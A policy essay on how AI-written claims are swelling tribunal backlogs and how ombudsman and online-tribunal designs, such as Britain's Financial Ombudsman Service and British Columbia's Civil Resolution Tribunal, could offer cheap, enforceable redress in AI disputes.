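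Tribunals elsewhere are falling behind. BCLP's *Record backlog at the employment tribunal in England and Wales* reports 68,192 open cases at the end of January 2026, up from 45,751 a year earlier. In March the tribunals' presidents attributed a 39% rise in claims to AI-generated submissions, according to didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case*. The tribunals now receive about 20 requests a month for interim relief, an urgent order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing. Such requests used to be rare because they seldom succeed.

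The backlog grew partly because the tribunals closed 27,398 cases that year, 19.6% fewer than the year before. At their earlier pace they would have closed about 6,700 more, which accounts for roughly 30% of the growth. Labour Hub's *Four years for a hearing* (2026) reports that the tribunals have 19% fewer judges than in 2022, and attributes people's use of chatbots to the shortage of free legal advice. AI may also have slowed the judges, if its long submissions take more time to read.

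These delays hurt other weak parties. One worker who filed in London in January 2025 has a hearing date in 2029. A worker with a strong claim who can't wait that long may settle for less because thousands of weaker claims are ahead of hers. Ombudsmen may face the same problem. Australia's financial complaints authority and New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal report similar patterns, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

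### The same tools on the other side

Lawyers and companies have AI too. In federal cases where both sides had lawyers, the average number of docket entries in the first 180 days rose by 23%, which Shah and Levy think may reflect lawyers' use of AI. Georgetown Law objects that people without lawyers are blamed for burdening the courts while companies that file in bulk, especially debt collectors, are ignored. It cites state court evidence that such companies use AI, but there is no good estimate of how many extra suits this has produced.

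Debt collectors may gain more than debtors from cheaper drafting because so many debtors never respond to lawsuits. Suppose a debt buyer collects an average of $250 from each person who defaults and nothing from anyone who fights. If 70% default, a suit brings in $175 on average, so the company won't file if each suit costs $200. If AI cuts the cost to $120, the company gains an average of $55 per suit and may file thousands. Chatbots could help debtors answer, but the default rate would have to fall below 48% before the suits lost money.

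Companies can also lose from the change. One Australian employer reported a nearly tenfold increase in contested dismissals since early 2024, and some companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars defending speculative claims. A large employer can absorb these costs, but a café owner who faces a long AI-written claim may be no richer or better informed than the worker who filed it.

Forecasts go well beyond these measurements. Shah and Levy expect a larger surge in state and local courts, which have simpler rules and usually lower fees, but they have not measured it. They also describe a possible arms race in which both sides file ever more documents without settling more disputes. Individuals might also overwhelm government agencies, which cannot easily add staff to answer them. That would reverse the usual advantage of repeat players, at least until the agencies automated their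 replies.

The number of judges will probably not keep up. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to magistrate judges and faster procedures.

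## Which designs make a remedy both cheap and enforceable?

If claims keep growing faster than the number of judges, weak parties will need an alternative to ordinary courts. Two public bodies already decide large numbers of disputes for people without lawyers and can make companies pay. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service hears complaints against banks, insurers and other financial firms. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, hears small claims online. Both are expensive to run, but others cover most or all of the cost, so the person complaining pays little or nothing. The table compares typical cases under these and two other designs.

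| Design | Who pays | Who picks the decider | Who supplies the evidence | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Financial firms | The service | Both sides, and the ombudsman can demand documents | The firm, if the consumer accepts |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Taxpayers, plus small fees from users | The tribunal, from members the province appoints | Each side | Both sides |
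| EU out-of-court body | The platform | The user picks the body | The platform, which often sends nothing | Nobody |
| Arbitration under a company's terms | Mostly the company | Both sides, or a provider the company chose | Each side | Both sides |

### An ombudsman that firms pay for

A customer of a British bank has to complain to the bank first. If the reply doesn't satisfy her, she can take the complaint to the ombudsman service for free. A case handler investigates and gives an initial assessment, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The ombudsman can require the bank to hand over documents, and a court can punish a refusal.

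If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the bank even if the bank disagrees, and she can ask a court to enforce it. She normally can't sue over the same complaint afterwards. If she rejects it, the bank owes her nothing under it, but she can still sue. She therefore gets an outsider's opinion of her case before risking money on a lawsuit.

According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, firms are paying a compulsory levy of £86 million in 2026/27, plus £680 for each case. A firm owes the case fee whether it wins or loses, but it falls to £500 if the firm wins a case brought by a professional representative, such as a claims company. IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service driving reform and delivering improvements* reports that each firm now gets a £2,000 allowance, which covers nearly three cases, so firms with few complaints pay no case fees.

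The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,872 new cases in the year to March 2026 and resolved 224,261, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Another 157,990 were still waiting, of which 92,956 could not go forward because of unsettled legal questions, mostly about commission on car loans. Excluding the car loan cases, the service resolved 46% of complaints within three months and 77% within six. Small claims in the county courts of England and Wales waited 48.5 weeks on average in April to June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. The two measures may not start from the same point, but the gap is large.

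The service is getting busier. It received 110,500 complaints between April and September 2026 (Professional Adviser, *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September*, 2026). It forecasts 273,100 for 2027/28, about 27% more than in 2025/26 (Professional Adviser, *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28*, 2026).

Consumers won 30% of complaints to the ombudsman in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). In April to June 2026 the rate was 26%, or 30% without the car loan cases. The rate looks low partly because firms have usually conceded many of the good complaints before they reach the ombudsman. In the second half of 2025, firms received 1.87 million complaints and upheld 55.5% of them (Credit Connect, *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m*, 2026). The rate also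 varies by product. The consumer group Which? found that the ombudsman sided with customers in more than half of home insurance cases (Visavadia, *Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims*, 2026).

### What firms object to

Firms object that they pay a fee even for a complaint with no merit. Suppose a customer wants £300 and has a 30% chance of winning. If the bank refuses and she goes to the ombudsman, the bank can expect to pay £770 (the £680 fee plus 30% of £300), so giving her the £300 would cost less. But many customers drop their complaints, and refusing costs the bank more on average only if over 39% of the customers it refuses go to the ombudsman. In the second half of 2025, firms rejected roughly 830,000 complaints, and the ombudsman received about 94,000, or one for every nine. The fee probably leads firms to pay off some weak complaints, especially from people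 who clearly intend to escalate, but it gives them little reason to pay everyone.

Claims companies caused a larger problem. In 2024/25 they and other professional representatives brought 152,772 cases to the Financial Ombudsman Service, half of the total. They brought most of the complaints about unaffordable lending, and almost half of these were withdrawn or abandoned. In April 2025 the service began charging representatives, who now pay £260 for a case they lose and £80 for one they win. Over the following year they brought 51,253 cases, and the share of all complaints withdrawn or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. The service says representatives' remaining cases are more likely to succeed. Some people with good claims may have lost a helper, but anyone who complains directly keeps all of any compensation.

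AI has brought weak arguments back in another form. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the service estimated, from a small sample, that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of replies to its initial assessments. The service thought AI had made some of these replies clearer, but others took staff a long time to check. *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026) describes the same problem from a firm's side. Buck, the chief executive of GSI Group, received a complaint covering seven subjects, from investment performance to data protection. Some points deserved an investigation, while others rested on assumptions that the firm could quickly check.

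Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service's reforms include a registration stage, so that staff investigate only complaints that are ready, and wider powers to dismiss cases. Charging consumers would also reduce weak complaints, but it would deter people who have good complaints and can't afford the fee.

Firms also complain that the decisions are hard to predict, because an ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". TheCityUK's *Our response to the HM Treasury review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2025) supported reforms to stop the service acting as a "quasi-regulator". According to HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), consumer groups replied that this discretion lets an ombudsman fit the result to the person.

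A bill introduced in May 2026 would give firms part of what they wanted. If a firm had followed the financial regulator's rules, the ombudsman would have to find that it acted fairly. The ombudsman would also have to ask the regulator about unclear rules, and either side could suggest this. Some consultation respondents expected firms to benefit more because they know the rules better, which is Galanter's point about repeat players. Firms also wanted a full right of appeal, but the reforms don't include one, as Osborne Clarke's *HM Treasury responds to the Financial Ombudsman Service reform consultation* (2026) notes.

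Firms can already ask a court whether an ombudsman got the law wrong. *FOS on the hook for millions in legal fees to Barclays* (Norman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the High Court quashed four decisions against Barclays, NatWest, Santander and Vanquis. The Financial Ombudsman Service had tried to get round a six-year limit on complaints by counting each day that a bank left an unfair credit deal uncorrected as a new event. Barclays alone spent about £830,000 on the case, and the court ordered the service to pay the banks' costs. Few customers could afford such a challenge, though they can reject a decision they dislike and sue the bank.

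### From a free questionnaire to a court order

The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000 in four stages.

1. The claimant answers an anonymous online questionnaire, which gives free legal information and template letters. If that doesn't solve the problem, she files a claim and the other side responds.
2. The two sides can negotiate on a confidential online platform.
3. A case manager helps them look for an agreement, which the tribunal can turn into an enforceable order.
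4. If they still disagree, a tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence. The winner can enforce the decision like a court order.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal usually refunds the fees if the two sides agree before the last stage, and people on low incomes can ask it to waive them. People used the questionnaire 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and a quarter of those uses led to a claim, according to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The tribunal suggests that many of the people who didn't file a claim solved their problem themselves, but some probably gave up.

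Of the 4,715 small claims the Civil Resolution Tribunal closed that year, 47% ended in an agreement or a withdrawal, 23% in a final decision, and 22% in a decision against someone who had not responded or had broken the rules. The tribunal counts agreements and withdrawals together because many people withdraw after settling, but its monthly figures list the two separately. In one month of 2026, claimants withdrew 232 small claims and only 22 ended in a recorded agreement. These figures don't show how many of the claimants who withdrew had received any money.

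A claimant can win by default here, as in American debt cases, but people who missed the notice can ask to have the decision cancelled. The tribunal granted 73 of 83 such requests, generally because the notice had never arrived.

The tribunal's main weakness in AI disputes is that each side has to supply its own evidence. In *Amimer v. Mills* (2024), a court held that the tribunal did not have to order an inspection that nobody had requested. Moffatt needed only a screenshot, but a user who needs a developer's logs would first have to know what to ask for. In another 2024 case, however, the court sent a decision back because the tribunal had not properly considered whether people without lawyers needed an oral hearing.

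Taxpayers cover almost all of the tribunal's cost. In 2024/25 it spent C$14.6 million and collected about C$635,000 in fees. The average dispute cost C$2,109, more than twice what Moffatt won, although small claims generally cost less. The budget has not kept up with demand. Open disputes rose by 30% in a year to 8,044, and the average small claim took 250 days. In a survey with a 4% response rate, 80% thought the tribunal had treated them fairly, but only 51% thought it had been quick enough, down from 67% two years earlier. The British service collects a fee for each case, so its income rises more readily with demand.

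Users also complain that the tribunal doesn't enforce its orders. If a company ignores one, the winner has to go to court to collect.

The tribunal has stronger powers over intimate images shared without consent. It can order a website or social media platform to remove an image and can fine a platform that disobeys. Applying for an order is free, and these claims took 58 days on average. In March 2026, the maximum damages it can award for such images rose from C$5,000 to C$75,000. The EU's out-of-court bodies can neither order a platform to act nor fine it.

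### One user, four routes

Suppose a company's AI assistant books a non-refundable $400 hotel room for the wrong week, and the company refuses to pay the user back. A thousand other users lost $400 the same way, and all of them deserve a refund. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative. The last two columns also count $400 for each person who avoids the mistake next year, to include the effect on later conduct.

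| Route | Take-up | Claimants who succeed | Value to each winner | Remedies per wronged user | Mistakes prevented next year | Total per wronged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 3% | 80% | $250 | $6.00 | 4%, worth $16 | $22.00 |
| Arbitration | 2% | 75% | $300 | $4.50 | none | $4.50 |
| Internal appeal | 30% | 40% | $380 | $45.60 | 2%, worth $8 | $53.60 |
| Ombudsman | 10% | 75% | $350 | $26.25 | 5%, worth $20 | $46.25 |

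The internal appeal wrongly rejects 60% of the people who use it, but it still comes out ahead because three times as many people use it as go to the ombudsman. Hardly anyone sues over $400, so most of the court's value comes from the ruling's effect on later mistakes.

The ranking depends heavily on the share of good appeals the company accepts. If it accepted 30% instead of 40%, the internal appeal would be worth $42.20 and the ombudsman would rank first. The order changes at about 34%. The company sets its own acceptance rate, and its users can't see it.

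A user can try both the company's appeal process and an ombudsman, because an ombudsman normally hears a complaint only after the company has refused it. Suppose a third of the people whose appeals fail go to the ombudsman, and 75% of them win. Remedies would then be worth $61.35 per wronged user, compared with $45.60 for the appeal alone. If the ombudsman's case fees also persuaded the company to accept 60% of appeals, the figure would rise to $78.90, and more than two-thirds of the improvement over the appeal alone would go to people who never contacted the ombudsman. British firms uphold more than half of complaints themselves, which may be partly due to such fees, although nobody knows what they would do without an ombudsman.

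### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Existing ombudsmen cover only some AI disputes. People who take bad financial advice from an AI platform probably can't use Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, according to its *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*.

Several groups have proposed something broader, an AI ombudsman. In 2022 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked regulators to appoint one to investigate complaints about AI and monitor problems with it, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, suggested one similar to the financial ombudsman, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues*. It wanted Parliament to do this through a data protection bill then under debate. That bill lapsed before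 the 2024 election, and the data law Parliament passed in 2025 did not create an AI ombudsman.

Other proposals rely on regulation or liability. The Australian Greens promised an Independent Regulator of Digital Rights at the 2025 election, which Labor won. The regulator would have started work in July 2026, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office. In Canada, Badri Narayanan has proposed liability laws that would make it easier to complain about AI and seek redress. No country seems to have set up a general AI ombudsman yet.

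Copying the British service would be harder than these proposals might suggest. A bank needs the regulator's permission to operate in Britain, so the regulator can punish it for ignoring an ombudsman. A chatbot company in California generally needs no such permission. Legislators would have to decide which companies must join, charge them fees, penalize those that disobey, and write rules for the ombudsman to apply. British ombudsmen can draw on a large body of financial regulation, yet firms still find them unpredictable. An AI ombudsman would have far less guidance on how much compensation to award for a wrongful suspension.

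Money alone would also not be enough. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* counts contesting and changing an AI system's decision as redress, along with compensation. The cooking creator, for instance, mainly wants her account back.

### Which features suit which dispute?

A family suing over a death needs to see the company's internal evidence and to be able to win a large award. A tribunal with a C$5,000 limit can't offer that, and an informal ombudsman would struggle with the expert evidence. Most respondents to the British Treasury's consultation agreed that very complex cases might belong elsewhere, such as in court. Court can still become cheaper for families if they share experts, or if judges presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, as the EU's new rules require. A public ruling matters more here than in most disputes because other families have to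 prove many of the same things.

Deciding claims one at a time makes little sense when a company has overcharged 50,000 users by $200 each. At the British ombudsman's average cost of £1,175 a case, deciding them all would cost about £59 million, for claims worth $10 million. The ombudsman received 73,328 car loan complaints in 2024/25 and could not progress many of them while the law was unsettled. It would be better for a court or regulator to decide the common question once and order refunds for everyone on the company's billing list, whether or not they complained. An ombudsman could still notice the pattern early, and the British reforms will require the ombudsman there to report such problems to the regulator.

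A suspended creator needs a fast order that the platform has to obey. Even a 58-day wait, which is how long British Columbia's tribunal takes in intimate-image cases, would cost the cooking creator $5,800. A better design would require the platform to identify the video immediately, or else restore the account during the review. Suspected fraud and serious danger would need an exception. Platforms might overuse it, so an outside body would have to check some of those cases. The platform should also pay more when it loses than when it wins, so that it has a reason to send its evidence. The British service consulted on charging by outcome in 2025, but respondents preferred charging by how far a case had gone.

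The dental firm depends on a developer and hopes to keep working with it, so it would rather have its service back than win damages a year later. British Columbia's sequence of private negotiation, help from a case manager and then a binding decision would suit it well if someone could order temporary access within a day or two. Britain's ombudsman service also offers a precedent, since it accepts small businesses' complaints against banks, which can likewise stop a firm from trading by closing its account. The service received about 2,800 complaints about business current accounts in 2025/26. But if the developer can end the contract with 30 days' notice, the dental firm could win its dispute and lose its supplier a month later, so it would also need a longer notice period and a rule against cutting off customers for complaining.
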